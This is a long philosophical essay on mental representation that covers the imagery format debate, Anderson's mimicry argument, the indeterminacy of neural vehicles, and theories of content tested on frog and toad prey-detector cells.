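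A format that makes one feature easier to read can make another harder. Suppose a brain keeps neuron *a* but replaces neuron *b* with one that is active whenever *y* is 1. The brain loses no information, because *b* can be worked out from *a* and *y*. Now *y* can be read from a single neuron, but the value of *b* is 1 only when exactly one of the two neurons is active, so a linear classifier can recover *b* correctly at most 75 per cent of the time.

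The brain seems to change signals from the retina in the same way that *c* does in the table, but on a much larger scale. A cup produces very different activity in the retina when it moves, turns or falls into shadow, so no weighted sum of retinal activity picks out cups in general. Further along the visual pathway, in the inferotemporal cortex, a weighted sum can identify the kind of object in view, as Hung and colleagues reported for monkeys in 2005. The stages in between cannot have added information about the image, apart from whatever memory contributes.

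Baker and colleagues note that an assumption about the downstream reader yields a notion of error, much as an assumption about a brain area's function does. A reader that can only add *a* and *b* and compare the total with 0.5 will treat "both active" as a case of *y*. We could call that a misrepresentation, but a reader that computed XOR would classify the same pattern correctly.

### The debate over mental images

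The dispute between Kosslyn and Pylyshyn made format a central topic in psychology in the 1970s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery* warns that "imagery" can mean the experience of picturing something or a picture-like representation behind that experience. Neither side doubted that people have the experience.

In 1971, Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler reported that when people judged whether two drawings showed the same object, their response time increased almost linearly with the angle between the objects. People seemed to rotate a mental image at a steady speed. Kosslyn found that people also took longer to check whether an imagined object had some property if he had told them to imagine it small, as if the detail were harder to see.

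Pylyshyn and others thought that the underlying representation was *propositional*, made up of statements that can be true or false and belong to no particular language. One such statement might give the length of a line or the angle between two lines. Supporters of mental images objected that this theory gave no reason to expect these results. Kosslyn and his colleague James Pomerantz argued that turning an object by 180 degrees should be especially easy in a propositional system, which could simply exchange left for right and top for bottom. But people take longer to mentally turn an object by 180 degrees than by 45.

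John R. Anderson, a psychologist who had supported the propositional side, replied that the image theory did no better. *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* (Anderson, 1978) pointed out that a computer can turn a grid of dots by 180 degrees with no more work than by one degree. The image theorist had added the assumption that rotation proceeds in small steps, and the propositional theorist could add the same assumption. Either theory could also explain why small images are slow to inspect. The images might be blurred, or people might call up fewer statements about an object they imagine small. Anderson concluded that in each case the data supported a claim about a process, which theorists had attributed to a format.

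### Anderson's mimicry argument

Anderson then argued that this was true in general. A theory of format makes no predictions without an account of the processes that operate on the representations, so experiments test a format and its processes as a pair. He claimed that for any such pair, someone can construct another that has a different format but produces the same behavior.

Anderson described a theory by three operations. *E* encodes a stimulus *S* as an internal representation, *T* transforms one representation into another, and *D* turns a representation into a response. The response to *S* after one step of transformation is therefore *D*(*T*(*E*(*S*))). Let *f* be a rule that translates each representation into a rival format. Anderson required that *f* give different representations different translations, that a computation could reverse it (the reverse is written *f*⁻¹), and that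 the rival theory encode every stimulus as the translation of its original encoding. A format that discards distinctions does not qualify, so a description containing only "a tilted R" cannot mimic an image that shows the exact angle of the tilt.

If these conditions hold, the rival theory can use the following operations:

E\*(S) = f(E(S))

T\*(x) = f(T(f⁻¹(x)))

D\*(x) = D(f⁻¹(x))

Each operation translates back into the old format, does what the original would have done and, if necessary, translates the result again. The translations cancel out, so the response is the same:

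D\*(T\*(E\*(S))) = D(T(E(S)))

The rival also has a step for each step of the original, so it can match the original's response times as well as its answers if corresponding steps take equally long.

Anderson illustrated the argument with an experiment in which people see a tilted letter and decide whether it is normal or mirror-reversed. In the image theory, a grid of 1s and 0s represents the letter, and the system rotates the grid in small steps until the letter is upright. If each step covers 5 degrees and takes 20 milliseconds (invented figures), a letter tilted by 90 degrees needs 18 steps, or 360 milliseconds, and an upside-down letter needs 36 steps, or 720 milliseconds. In the propositional theory, a set of statements describes the letter's strokes, how they join and the angle of its axis. The system changes the stated angle by 5 degrees at each step, which also takes 20 milliseconds,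 so both theories predict the same increase in response time with tilt.

The example is in one way better than the proof. The proof guarantees only a clumsy rival that keeps translating back and forth, whereas the propositional theory of rotation never builds a grid and simply updates a number.

### Timing, simplicity and the brain

The psychologist Frederick Hayes-Roth replied in *Distinguishing theories of representation* (1978) that the theorem did not support Anderson's conclusions. Among other things, he denied that the states of an image theory and a propositional theory must correspond through a reversible rule, and that a propositional theory deserves equal credit merely because someone can make it fit data that favoured images. He held that differences in representation can make a qualitative difference to performance.

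One such difference might be speed. Suppose the rival has to translate into a grid, rotate it and translate back, and each operation takes 20 milliseconds. It would need 60 milliseconds for a step that takes 20 under the image theory, so it would have to run three times as fast to keep up. Anderson accepted that knowledge of how fast the brain works might rule out such a speed-up, but thought nobody knew enough to do so.

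Pylyshyn agreed that one can test a format only together with a process, and Anderson quoted him on the point. But he denied that this left the choice of format indeterminate. Physicists do not begin to doubt a particle's existence just because some theory nobody has thought of might also fit their data, and he saw no reason to hold psychology to a different standard. He proposed identifying the mind's basic operations independently before using them to explain results. A basic operation, in his view, must not vary with what people know or want. If people rotated a mental image more slowly when they believed the object was heavy, the speed of rotation would reflect their knowledge of heavy objects and be little evidence of the image's format. Pylyshyn thought many of the operations proposed at the time failed this test.

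The comparison with physics is not entirely fair to Anderson, because he gave a method for building a rival theory and did not just point out that one might exist. But a rival built this way contains all the machinery of the original theory plus two translators, so anyone who cares about simplicity will prefer the original. Anderson said explicitly that his proof did not show that the two theories were equally simple. He thought simplicity might eventually show whether people have separate codes for pictures and words or a single code for both, but not whether a given code is pictorial or propositional.

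Simplicity can also conflict with efficiency. A single code is simpler because it requires only one set of psychological laws. But Anderson observed that the programming language INTERLISP had gained arrays and strings because doing everything with its original lists was too slow, even though lists can hold the same information. He took this as an argument that people have three codes: one for spatial information, one for verbal sequences and one for abstract statements. He answered his critics in *Further arguments concerning representations for mental imagery* (1979).

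His conclusion had always contained an exception for decisive physiological data. He thought it would be unreasonable to go on doubting if someone found a grid on the surface of the brain that matched the picture a person was imagining. In 1978 the evidence mostly concerned differences between the hemispheres. He found this unhelpful, since the right hemisphere could store statements about visual matters and the left could store statements about words.

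Later brain imaging came closer. Kosslyn (1994) describes an experiment in which people did the same task with large and small imagined objects, and brain activity peaked in different places for the two sizes. Because the task was the same, it could not explain the difference, and the researchers checked response times to make sure that people were using imagery. Visual areas at the back of the brain contain maps of the visual field, so one would expect this result if imagining an object lays it out on such a map. But a propositional theorist could still say that the brain stores statements about large and small objects in different places. And, as with any recording, the activity might play no part in how people answer.

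### Whether interventions break the tie

Anderson assumed that experimenters can control the stimulus and observe the response but cannot change anything in between. Even if they could intervene directly on the brain, some interventions would not distinguish the two theories. Suppose an experimenter could copy a person's whole internal state from one trial into another halfway through a rotation, so that a person who had seen an R was now in the state produced by a tilted F. On the image theory, the F's grid would continue turning, and the person would respond to an F. On the propositional theory, the statements about the F would be updated in the same way, and the person would give the same response at the same time. The equations above hold for any state that has a translation, however the system got into it, so replacing one such state with another can never distinguish the theories.

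Changing part of a state is more informative. Suppose damage has destroyed one corner of the grid. On the image theory, any part of the letter that rotates through that corner will vanish, so people should make more mistakes about letters that start at a steeper tilt, and the missing part should depend on the direction of rotation. On the propositional theory, damage might delete the statement about one stroke, and that stroke should then be missing at every angle. A propositional theorist could add processes that delete the right strokes at the right angles, but would have to add more for every new kind of damage, and the result would soon look like a description of a grid.

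Interventions can decide between two theories if each specifies the parts of the state and what happens when one is missing. Stimulating MT or a face patch shows that the activity matters and shifts behaviour in a particular way, but it does not reveal this much about the parts. Artificial networks allow much finer experiments, though researchers must choose how to map parts of a theory onto parts of the network. In a brain, it is often unclear what the parts are. Any appeal to neural data faces a related difficulty. In *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, Buller argues that one cannot hold both that computational models explain human thinking and that the kinds of state in those models have no matching kinds of brain state. If every brain, or the same brain on different days, could store a grid in an entirely different way, it would be hard to know what damage to a corner of the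 grid would look like.

### Which neural pattern is the vehicle?

In *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem*, Mace argues that neuroscientists have no settled way to say which of several overlapping patterns of activity is the vehicle, the one that does the representing. When a neuron fires in response to a tilted bar, the vehicle might be each spike, the sequence of spikes, or the firing rate compared with the neuron's usual rate. For a group of neurons, it might be which cells are active, how they connect to each other, or where they send signals.

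The format of a neural signal depends on whether later processes respond to the timing of spikes or only to their number. A neuron that can fire at most once in each of five 20-millisecond slots can take six values, from 0 to 5, if later processes respond only to the number of spikes. It can take 32 if they also respond to timing. By Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani's standard, these are different formats, even though the recording is the same. Their description of the place cells explicitly assumes that firing rate is what matters.

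An experimenter could test this by forcing the neuron to fire two spikes in different slots on different trials, and checking whether anything downstream changes. But real interventions are seldom so precise. Mace, in *On Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience*, uses the example of the *engram*, the lasting change in the brain that stores a memory. Researchers have proposed that engrams consist of molecules, of synapses (the connections between neurons) or of whole groups of neurons. Changing any of these also changes other things in the brain. When a researcher reactivates a group of neurons that was active during learning, this also drives the synapses between those neurons and the molecules inside them. If the animal then behaves as if it remembers, the result fits all three proposals.

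Another problem is how to recognize the same vehicle twice. Repeating a finding with different animals and tools requires a standard for what counts as the same pattern. That standard can't be an exact match, because no two brains have the same number of cells in the same positions with the same connections, and the connections in a single brain change over time. Researchers therefore simplify, perhaps by describing a group by the percentage of neurons active in a region or by smoothing out the timing of spikes. Mace thinks this is sensible practice, but it may discard the properties that the brain uses. If timing matters, a researcher who averages it away will find a stable, repeatable pattern with the wrong format.

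Mace describes this as a gap in knowledge, so better tools might help close it. She nevertheless calls it radical, because researchers usually close such gaps by comparing results across methods, which already depends on knowing what counts as the same pattern. She concludes that we should take a pragmatic view of vehicles. That may be too quick, since biologists have often started with rough classifications and improved them as they learned more. But the gap does mean that a claim about the format of a neural state is at present only as secure as the choice of vehicle behind it.

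### Usable by whom?

Agreeing on the vehicle does not settle whether its format makes a given feature usable, because that depends on the reader. Baker and colleagues compare the retina to an encrypted file, which represents its contents only for people with the key. In the same sense, one might say that your retina represents which object is in view for you, because the rest of your brain can decode it, but not for an onlooker with less computing power. The linear classifier is only one possible reader. It may be too weak, since some single neurons can do more than add up their inputs. It may also be too strong, since it can draw on every neuron in a recording, while a real neuron receives input from relatively few.

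Interventions can help to identify the actual reader. If an experimenter sets *a* and *b* in the example above and finds that "both active" has the same effects as "both silent", then something downstream is responding to *y*. But this doesn't settle whether *c* is part of the representation or the first part of the reader. If *c* is part of the representation, *y* is easy to read and the reader only has to add. If *c* is part of the reader, the representation consists of *a* and *b* alone, *y* is hard to read from it, and the reader has to do a more complex computation. The wiring and the results of every possible intervention are the same in both cases. Someone might argue that *c* belongs to the representation if several other processes also draw on it, or to the reader if it serves only one of them. Either argument would depend on what those processes do for the animal.

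## Content, and why a causal profile leaves it open

Suppose a researcher has settled every question about format for one cell in a frog's brain. She knows that the cell's firing is the vehicle, and she knows which later cells respond to it and what they compute. She may still not know what the firing represents.

In an invented case, a researcher spends a summer beside a pond recording from a nerve cell in a frog. The cell fires 1,000 times, 900 times when a fly passes and 100 times when a pellet of plant debris, which frogs cannot digest, drifts by. The frog snaps every time. When she stimulates the cell with nothing in view, the frog snaps at the air, and when she silences it, the frog lets flies go past. Three colleagues propose different contents for the firing.

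| Proposed content | Errors in 1,000 firings | What went wrong when the frog snapped at a pellet |
|---|---|---|
| Small dark moving thing | 0 | The cell was right, but later processes treat every such thing as a meal |
| Fly or pellet | 0 | The cell was right, but later processes treat pellets like flies |
| Fly | 100 | The cell was wrong, and later processes acted sensibly on a false report |

All three colleagues expect stimulation to produce a snap and silencing to prevent one, though they will disagree about whether the stimulated frog hallucinates a fly or only a small dark moving thing. In general, the more specific the content, the more errors there are to explain. Roche and Sober, in *Hypotheses that Attribute False Beliefs*, illustrate this with a frog that swallows flies and beebees (airgun pellets). "That's a fly" is more liable to be wrong than "that's a dark object", because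 all flies are dark objects but not all dark objects are flies.

Anderson's argument about format turned on a similar freedom, except that there the theorist adjusted the processes instead of the account of error.

### The argument step by step

1. A hypothesis about content gives the conditions under which the state is correct. It implies nothing about when the state occurs, or what it does, until someone adds an account of when the state is in error.
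2. For a given causal profile, there are several incompatible contents, each of which implies that profile when someone adds a suitable account of error.
3. The profile does not mark any occurrence of the state as correct or mistaken.
4. Therefore, the profile does not determine which of these contents is right.

The definition of a causal profile leaves open how far from the neural state the causes and effects can extend. They might stop at the frog's skin, or include the fly, or even the flies that the frog's ancestors ate.

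The claim that a content implies nothing without an account of error seems right. If the cell's firing means *fly*, the cell may still not fire at the next fly, since the light may be poor. The reply that a state must at least be right most of the time is already a rough account of error, and people who rely on it need to justify it.

Some contents clearly don't fit. *Elephant*, for example, would make all 1,000 firings mistakes. New experiments can also count against a hypothesis. If the researcher shows the frog drifting seeds and the cell fires, the colleague who favours *fly or pellet* must either admit some errors or change her proposal to *fly, pellet or seed*. If the cell ignores the seeds, the colleague who favours *small dark moving thing* must either say that the cell misses some small dark moving things or narrow her description. But the argument requires only that two or three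 contents still fit, and no experiment of this kind will force anyone to call the firings at pellets errors.

It does seem wrong to lengthen the list every time the cell fires at something new. Roche and Sober give this complaint a statistical form. They use the Akaike Information Criterion, a score that rewards a model's fit to the data and penalizes each adjustable parameter, to argue that a simple model that allows for errors should often predict new data better than a complex one that does not. This is good advice for someone with a limited sample. But they offer it as a guide to evidence about content and set aside the question of what makes a content the right one. If the profile were complete, there would be no new data to predict, and the long list would be an accurate record of what makes the cell fire.

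The weakest step is the move to the conclusion. With the right rule, we might be able to identify the errors from a profile even though it doesn't label them, just as anyone can find the largest town in a table of populations that doesn't mark it.

One simple rule is that the rare cases are the errors. That would make the 100 firings at pellets mistakes, but the rule fails for states that are often wrong for good reason. An animal that flees from ten shadows for every hawk may be doing well, because a false alarm does it little harm and a missed hawk could kill it.

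Roche and Sober show that a frog can do better by having a separate state for flies even if that state is usually false. They compare a frog that has a single state for flies and beebees, and eats whenever it is in that state, with a frog that has a separate state for each, eats only in the fly state, and often confuses the two. In one of their cases, beebees are five times as common as flies, eating a beebee lowers fitness by 80 units, and eating a fly raises it by 2. Suppose the second frog mistakes 90 per cent of flies for beebees and 90 per cent of beebees for flies. If each frog meets 100 flies and 500 beebees, the first eats them all, gaining 200 units and losing 40,000. The second eats 10 flies and 450 beebees, gaining 20 units and losing 36,000. The second frog ends up 3,820 units better off, although its fly state was false on 450 of 460 occasions.

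Roche and Sober leave open whether such an unreliable state could be a belief about flies. They stipulate what the states mean. Anyone who had only a record of the state's causes would suppose it meant *beebee*. The main reason to think otherwise is that the frog eats when it is in that state, and flies are worth eating.

### Disjunction and distance

Two classical problems show how hard it is to find a better rule. One is the disjunction problem, as in the earlier example of Joan mistaking a small fox for a cat. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jerry Fodor gave the problem its best-known form in 1984.

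The distance problem (philosophers usually say "distality") concerns causes that follow one another. Light from a fly forms an image on the frog's retina, the image drives the cell, the cell drives the snap, and the snap puts food in the frog's stomach. The firing could be about the retinal image, the fly or the food. Experiments that interfere with the chain tend to favour the nearest cause. If a researcher projects a moving spot onto the retina, the cell fires without a fly, and if she blurs the image, the cell stays silent when a fly goes past. By the usual causal standards, the cell follows the image and not the fly. But the same is true of a person's visual response to a chair, even though that response guides her in walking over to the chair and sitting on it.

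Some ocean bacteria illustrate the problem. They contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to their deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Dretske at first took this for a natural case of misrepresentation, then saw that it was one only if the magnets indicate oxygen-free sediment. If they indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they are still accurate when the bar magnet is present. Dretske suggested that a state represents the distant condition when the creature can learn any number of new ways to detect that condition, because there is then no fixed list of nearer causes for the state to represent. Philosophers still dispute whether this works.

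Roche and Sober's *Disjunction and Distality* examines theories of content that rely only on probabilities and causal order, and none of them can solve both the disjunction problem and the distality problem. On one such theory, a state represents whatever is most probable given that state. In the pond, when the cell fires, the probability that a fly is present is 90 per cent and the probability that a fly or a pellet is present is 100 per cent, so the firing would represent a fly or a pellet. The disjunction can never be less probable than a fly alone, because whenever there is a fly, there is also a fly or a pellet.

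Another theory reverses the comparison, so that a state's content is whatever would make that state most probable. Suppose 1,000 flies and 200 pellets passed the frog that summer, and the cell fired at 90 per cent of the flies, 50 per cent of the pellets and 83 per cent of the two together. *Fly* now makes firing more probable than *fly or pellet* does, so the responses to pellets count as errors. But suppose also that the right kind of image crossed the retina 1,010 times, and that the cell fired on 1,000 of those occasions. The retinal image then becomes the content, because it makes firing 99 per cent probable. Whatever the numbers, the cell cannot be more likely to fire given a fly than given the image, because a fly can affect the cell only through the image.

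Roche and Sober tested eight basic theories and 240 combinations of them. Some could handle disjunction and others distance, but none could handle both. The result has limited scope because these theories cover only what leads up to a state, whereas a complete causal profile also includes what the state would cause.

Fodor's own solution, which he gave in slightly different versions in 1987 and 1990, relies on what would happen if causal connections were broken. Foxes cause Joan's cat belief only because cats do. If cats stopped causing it, foxes would stop too, but if she learned to recognize foxes, cats would still cause it. Because the dependence runs only one way, the belief is about cats on his account. The researcher could run the same tests on the frog's cell. She would probably find that flies make it fire only because they are small, dark and moving, since a fly that sat still would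 have no effect. Fodor's rule would then imply that the cell represents *small dark moving thing*, and that its firings at pellets are not errors. Someone who was sure that the cell's function was to find food could accept all these results and conclude that the rule was wrong.

### Content as functional role

Another family of views holds that a state's content is its role, so a complete causal profile leaves nothing open. *Inferentialism, Australian-Style* gives the example of a mental symbol, AND. If a thinker who accepts P and accepts Q goes on to accept "P AND Q", and accepting "P AND Q" leads her to accept P and accept Q, the symbol means *and*, and it would be odd to insist that it might really mean *or*.

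The fullest early defence is Block (1986), *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, which takes a thought's *conceptual role* to be its total causal role, abstractly described. Block compares this to the culinary role of herring, which includes their causal relations to human dining but not to plankton or seals. Similarly, a thought's conceptual role includes only the relations that have to do with reasoning, decision and the like. Block (1998), *Semantics, conceptual role*, adds that the role, like a causal profile, covers possible effects as well as actual ones. It leaves out effects with no bearing on meaning, such as any benefit happy thoughts may have for the immune system.

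The trade-off between content and error arises again within the role. Suppose a thinker uses AND as above 999 times in 1,000, but fails to draw the usual conclusion when she is exhausted. She may mean *and* and occasionally make a mistake, or she may mean something more complicated and make no mistake. Block raises the general question of whether to define roles by how people actually reason or by how they ought to reason, and prefers not to choose. If roles are defined by how people actually reason, common fallacies such as the gambler's fallacy become part of what their thoughts mean. Defining roles by how people ought to reason requires a standard of good reasoning that the causal facts alone do not supply.

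He also admits that it is hard to say which parts of the role matter. If one person infers from TIGER to DANGEROUS and another doesn't, it is unclear whether they mean the same by TIGER, and whether a disagreement about ANIMAL would be any different. He guesses that a scientific theory would replace "same meaning" and "different meaning" with degrees of similarity. On that approach, if the cells of two frogs had slightly different effects, their firing would have slightly different contents, and the question of whether it means exactly *fly* would be too precise.

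### Twin Earth and the narrow profile

Block's roles run from the sense organs to bodily movements, so they form a *narrow profile*. His theory has a second factor that connects thoughts to things in the world, and he does not claim that a narrow profile settles what a thought refers to.

The reason comes from a thought experiment of Hilary Putnam's. Twin Earth is just like Earth, except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is not H2O but a different compound, XYZ, which nobody can tell from water by ordinary means. Block imagines himself and his Twin Earth double with their trousers on fire, each standing beside a swimming pool. Each thinks that water puts out fires, and each jumps in. Their narrow profiles match, but one is thinking about H2O and the other about XYZ.

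A human body is mostly water, so nobody on Twin Earth could be an exact copy of anyone here. Another of Block's examples avoids this quibble. Two identical teenagers on the two planets think "Michael Jackson struts", each about her own planet's star. The star on Twin Earth can't strut and uses a stuntman, so one thought is true and the other is false, and nothing inside either girl's head explains the difference.

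A more serious objection is that the story shows less than Putnam thought. Piccinini (2022), in *Situated Neural Representations*, considers such cases exotic and thinks that if one did arise, the thought would be about both substances. Jade is a real example. The word covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which people could not distinguish before modern chemistry, and it did not mean only jadeite to someone who lived where there was no nephrite. The view is reasonable for jade, where a single community used one word for both stones. It applies less clearly to two planets that have never been in contact, and it hardly applies to the teenagers, each of whom surely has one singer in mind.

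Block accepts what Putnam says about reference but thinks psychology also needs something that the doubles share. He imagines a tour bus with travellers from both planets, who have the same relevant genes and have received the same bodily stimulation. If only half of them believe that water is wet, something that has left no trace in anyone's body or brain must account for the difference, which Block compares to action at a distance. The shared part, which he calls *narrow content*, explains why both doubles jump. It also determines what a thought would refer to in each setting, which is H2O if the thinker grew up on Earth and XYZ if she grew up on Twin Earth. Fodor once accused him of a "fallacy of subtraction", arguing that what remains of content without its relation to the world may not be content. Block replied that he needed only a determinant of content, whatever people chose to call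 it. This seems fair, but Block thereby concedes that the narrow profile cannot settle what a thought is about without the setting.

### The wide profile

Gilbert Harman proposed including the setting in the profile from the start. Block calls Harman's roles "long-armed" because they include the things that people see and handle. A concept is the concept of red partly because it is involved in perceiving red objects. A *wide profile* of this kind distinguishes the doubles, since one interacts with H2O and the other with XYZ.

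But suppose an astronaut from Earth comes down in a lake on Twin Earth and radios home that she is surrounded by water. Putnam would say that her message is false. Yet she is seeing and swimming in XYZ, so the message would be true if her present dealings fixed its content. Harman answers that the role depends on the *normal context*, meaning the stuff to which she normally applies the word. Block objects that Harman is adding a theory of reference under another name. The word "normal" also serves as an account of error, because it determines which of her dealings show what she means and which are mistakes.

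Piccinini gives the most developed reason to think that a wide profile can be enough to fix content. On his view, the brain builds a simulation of the body and its surroundings, uses it to guide behaviour, and corrects it with feedback from the results. A state of the simulation represents a dog because the brain has learned to activate it to keep track of dogs, predict what they will do and act accordingly. Its content is an aspect of its causal powers. This would also explain how content can affect behaviour, which is puzzling if content is something beyond the physical state.

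He answers the distance problem by pointing out that the links of the causal chain behave differently from one another when the animal acts. When an animal moves its eyes, the image on its retina shifts, but the object stays where it was. A brain that has to predict what it will see next, and act successfully, must pick out what is stable about the object and discard what belongs only to the image. This is an advance because it turns a philosophical question into one that experiments can address. If signals from the frog's cell allow for the frog's own movements, we have a reason to say they are about something out in the pond. But the answer works only for organisms with such a simulation, and a bacterium steered by a magnet presumably has none.

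For Piccinini, a state misrepresents when it makes worse predictions than another state that was available to the system. On a dark night, for example, an animal may activate its cow state in response to a horse. That state yields predictions about what the animal in front of it will look like close up, what noise it will make and what footprints it will leave. When these predictions fail, a well-functioning brain will switch to its horse state.

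Whether the cell's firing at a pellet is an error therefore depends on what other states the frog has. If the frog has a separate state for inedible objects and switches to it after tasting the pellet, the firing was an error. If the cell is the frog's only means of representing small moving objects, the frog had no better state to use, and it is hard to see how the firing could have been an error. Two frogs could have cells that respond to exactly the same things and cause the same snaps, and only one of the frogs would be making mistakes.

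Piccinini thinks the content need not be more precise than the animal requires. If *fly*, *food* and *small dark moving thing* pick out the same objects throughout its ecological niche, he sees no point in choosing among them. This works when the labels differ only in far-fetched situations, but they also differ in a pond where a tenth of the cell's firings are at pellets. If the researcher threw the pellets in, they may lie outside the niche, but if they drift there every summer, they are part of it. Whether the cell made any errors then partly depends on where someone draws the boundary of the niche.

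Piccinini's account also uses more than a list of causes and effects. In it, the brain corrects its errors if it is *functioning properly*, and he defines functions as stable contributions to an organism's goals of survival, development, reproduction and helping others. He also holds that learning, within limits set by evolution, gave the states their content.

### Swampman and history

Donald Davidson's 1987 story of Swampman tests whether content depends on the past. A freak collision of particles in a swamp produces an exact physical copy of Davidson. Swampman would walk into Davidson's house and make remarks that Davidson's friends found witty. He has the same narrow profile as Davidson and, if he takes Davidson's place, the same wide profile from then on. He differs from Davidson only in having no past.

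On the most common teleosemantic theories, content depends on what natural selection or learning favoured in the past. Swampman's brain has no such history, so on these theories his states have no content, and a frog formed the same way would not be misrepresenting anything when it snapped at a pellet. If these theories are right, a state's present wide profile leaves open whether it has any content.

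The main reason for accepting this odd result is that a thing can have a function it fails to perform. A damaged pineal gland that cannot secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it. But if a function is just part of what a thing is actually disposed to do, as causal roles in functionalist theories often are, nothing can have a function it cannot perform. A complete profile of the frog's cell includes its response to pellets, and on this view nothing in the profile implies that the cell should have responded otherwise. Some philosophers reply that abnormal functioning is simply unusual functioning, which restates the rule about rare cases.

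Most people nevertheless feel that Swampman would have thoughts. If he is conscious, for instance, it may seem to him that there is something red in front of him, which already looks like a state with content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several responses. Neander and Millikan think the intuition is mistaken. In 1700, it was natural to suppose that there could be water that was not H2O, and we may be just as wrong to suppose that there could be thoughts without a history. Papineau thinks the intuition may be right but does not matter, because his theory is about what thoughts are in the actual world and Swampman is only a possibility. Critics have answered both responses, and some point to actual cases that resemble Swampman.

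Other philosophers keep functions but drop the requirement of a history. According to Bence Nanay, a trait has a function if performing it would contribute to the organism's fitness, so Swampman's eyes would have functions from his first moment. Piccinini's functions also depend much less on the past than Neander's do. The thought experiment cannot settle which view is right, since each side accepts its own verdict on Swampman, but it shows what someone who relies on a present profile must believe about him.

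History does not guarantee a single answer either. Neander describes an antelope population in which selection favoured an altered form of haemoglobin. The altered form increased oxygen uptake, which let the antelopes move to higher ground, where richer pasture improved their health and their chances of breeding. Selection favoured the trait for all of these effects, so its function might be any of them or the whole sequence. A complete history of the frog's cell would present the same difficulty, because the cells of the frog's ancestors both responded to small dark moving things and brought in food. Neander and Millikan both have principles for choosing among such effects, but they arrive at different contents for the frog.

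### Which profile, and on whose premises

| Profile | What it covers | Cases it does not separate |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Causes and effects from the sense organs to the muscles | A thinker on Earth and her double on Twin Earth |
| Wide | The same, plus present causes and effects in the surroundings | Davidson and Swampman in Davidson's place |
| Wide, with history | The same, plus past learning and selection | A cell selected for responding to small dark moving things and one selected for finding food, when the same events did both |

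Most participants in this debate, including Putnam and Harman, agree that a narrow profile leaves content open. Block agrees about reference but thinks the narrow profile settles another part of meaning. Anyone who disagreed about reference would have to say that the two teenagers were thinking about the same singer.

There is no such agreement about the wide profile, which leaves content open for anyone who accepts a historical theory of function. Nanay and Piccinini can reply that whether flies nourish frogs is one more causal fact, and that a complete wide profile already contains it. But to conclude that the cell misrepresented the pellets, they also need a principle that ties content to what benefits the animal. Someone who thinks that what the cell responds to determines its content can accept every causal fact in the profile and reject that principle. The same is true of a profile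 that includes the past.

An unlabelled causal profile therefore leaves the content open for someone who has only the profile. Someone who also knew the correct theory of content, if there is one, might be able to work out the content from the causal facts, much as one can find the largest town in a table of populations. The three colleagues at the pond are not in that position. They could agree about every actual and possible firing and still disagree about whether the cell had made 100 mistakes or none, because they have different views of what the cell is for, or of whether its function matters.

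## The frog's prey detector and theories of content

The three colleagues at the pond could use a teleosemantic theory to get from the causal facts to a content, but supporters of these theories disagree about how selection or learning determines that content. They have argued for decades over one example, the cells that frogs and toads use to find food. Physiologists have used real animals to do many of the experiments imagined in the pond story.

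### What the experiments found

Lettvin and colleagues recorded from single fibres in the optic nerves of frogs. One group of fibres responded to small, dark objects with a curved edge that moved against their background. These fibres did not respond when the researchers waved a colour photograph of a frog's habitat in front of the eye. They fired strongly when the researchers moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when the researchers fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together. The features that trigger these fibres are quite specific, but a pellet of the right size, moving in the right way, has them as much as a fly does.

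The work on toads goes further into the brain. In *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads*, the neuroethologist Ewert summarizes experiments that began in the early 1960s. He and his coworkers moved black shapes around a common toad at constant speed against a white background and counted how often it turned towards them. They lengthened a strip along its direction of movement, lengthened it across that direction, or enlarged a square in both dimensions at once. Within limits, a strip attracted the toad when it moved lengthwise but not when it moved crosswise, whatever its direction of travel. The laboratory called the strip a "worm" in the first case and an "anti-worm" in the second.

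T5.2 cells in the toad's optic tectum share this preference, though its retinal cells do not. Ewert's group recorded from T5.2 cells in freely moving toads. When a worm strip entered the part of the visual field that one cell covered, the cell's firing rose steeply, and the toad turned towards the strip shortly after the peak. Another cell, which covered the area straight ahead, fired rapidly before the toad snapped and went silent as the snap began. When the researchers presented the strip crosswise, a T5.2 cell fired only once or twice and the toad sat motionless. When a toad was inattentive and ignored even the worm strip, the cells responded weakly, but still more to the worm than to the anti-worm.

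The researchers also intervened. An electric current in the layer of the tectum that contains these cells made toads orient and snap as if prey were present. Damage to the pretectum, which normally inhibits the tectum in toads, had a striking effect on a cell that the researchers recorded both before and after the damage. Afterwards it fired in a strong burst at the worm and the anti-worm alike. The toad now treated every moving object as prey, and it no longer fled from anything. (In zebrafish larvae, by contrast, stimulating certain pretectal neurons launches a hunt.)

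Ewert set out five questions about a proposed prey detector: whether cells exist that respond best to the stimulus that releases the behaviour, whether their firing correlates with the behaviour in a moving animal, whether it weakens when the animal is unresponsive, whether stimulating the area releases the behaviour, and whether the animal loses its selectivity if the cells lose theirs. The toad experiments support a yes to all five, which is an unusually full causal profile, but none of the questions concerns which firings are mistakes.

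Philosophers often treat frogs and toads as interchangeable, which is risky here. Ewert reports that the preference for the worm strip is clearest in common toads and weakest in water frogs, so evidence that a toad's cells respond to something wormlike is only weak evidence about a frog's cells.

### The rival contents

The main candidates for the T5.2 cells differ over which of their firings are errors.

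| Proposed content | Healthy toad, black strip moving lengthwise | Toad with pretectal damage, black strip moving crosswise |
|---|---|---|
| Small dark moving thing | Correct | Correct |
| Wormlike moving thing | Correct | Error |
| Prey, or toad food | Error | Error |
| *Snap there* | Not a report, so neither true nor false | Not a report, so neither true nor false |

*Prey* and *toad food* are also different contents, since a diseased worm is prey but may be bad food. For the frog, whose cells show little preference for strips that move lengthwise, the usual candidate contents are *small dark moving thing*, *fly* and *frog food*.

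### Millikan: what the consumer needs

The philosopher Ruth Millikan treats a representation as a message that a producer sends and one or more consumers act on, where selection or learning has shaped producer and consumers to cooperate. When a beaver slaps its tail on the water, for example, other beavers dive. To find out what the slap means, Millikan looks at the past occasions when diving in response to a slap helped beavers and so preserved the habit, and asks what had to be the case for it to help in the usual way. There had to be danger at that place and time, because diving when there is no danger only wastes energy. So a slap means that there is danger at the time and place of the slap.

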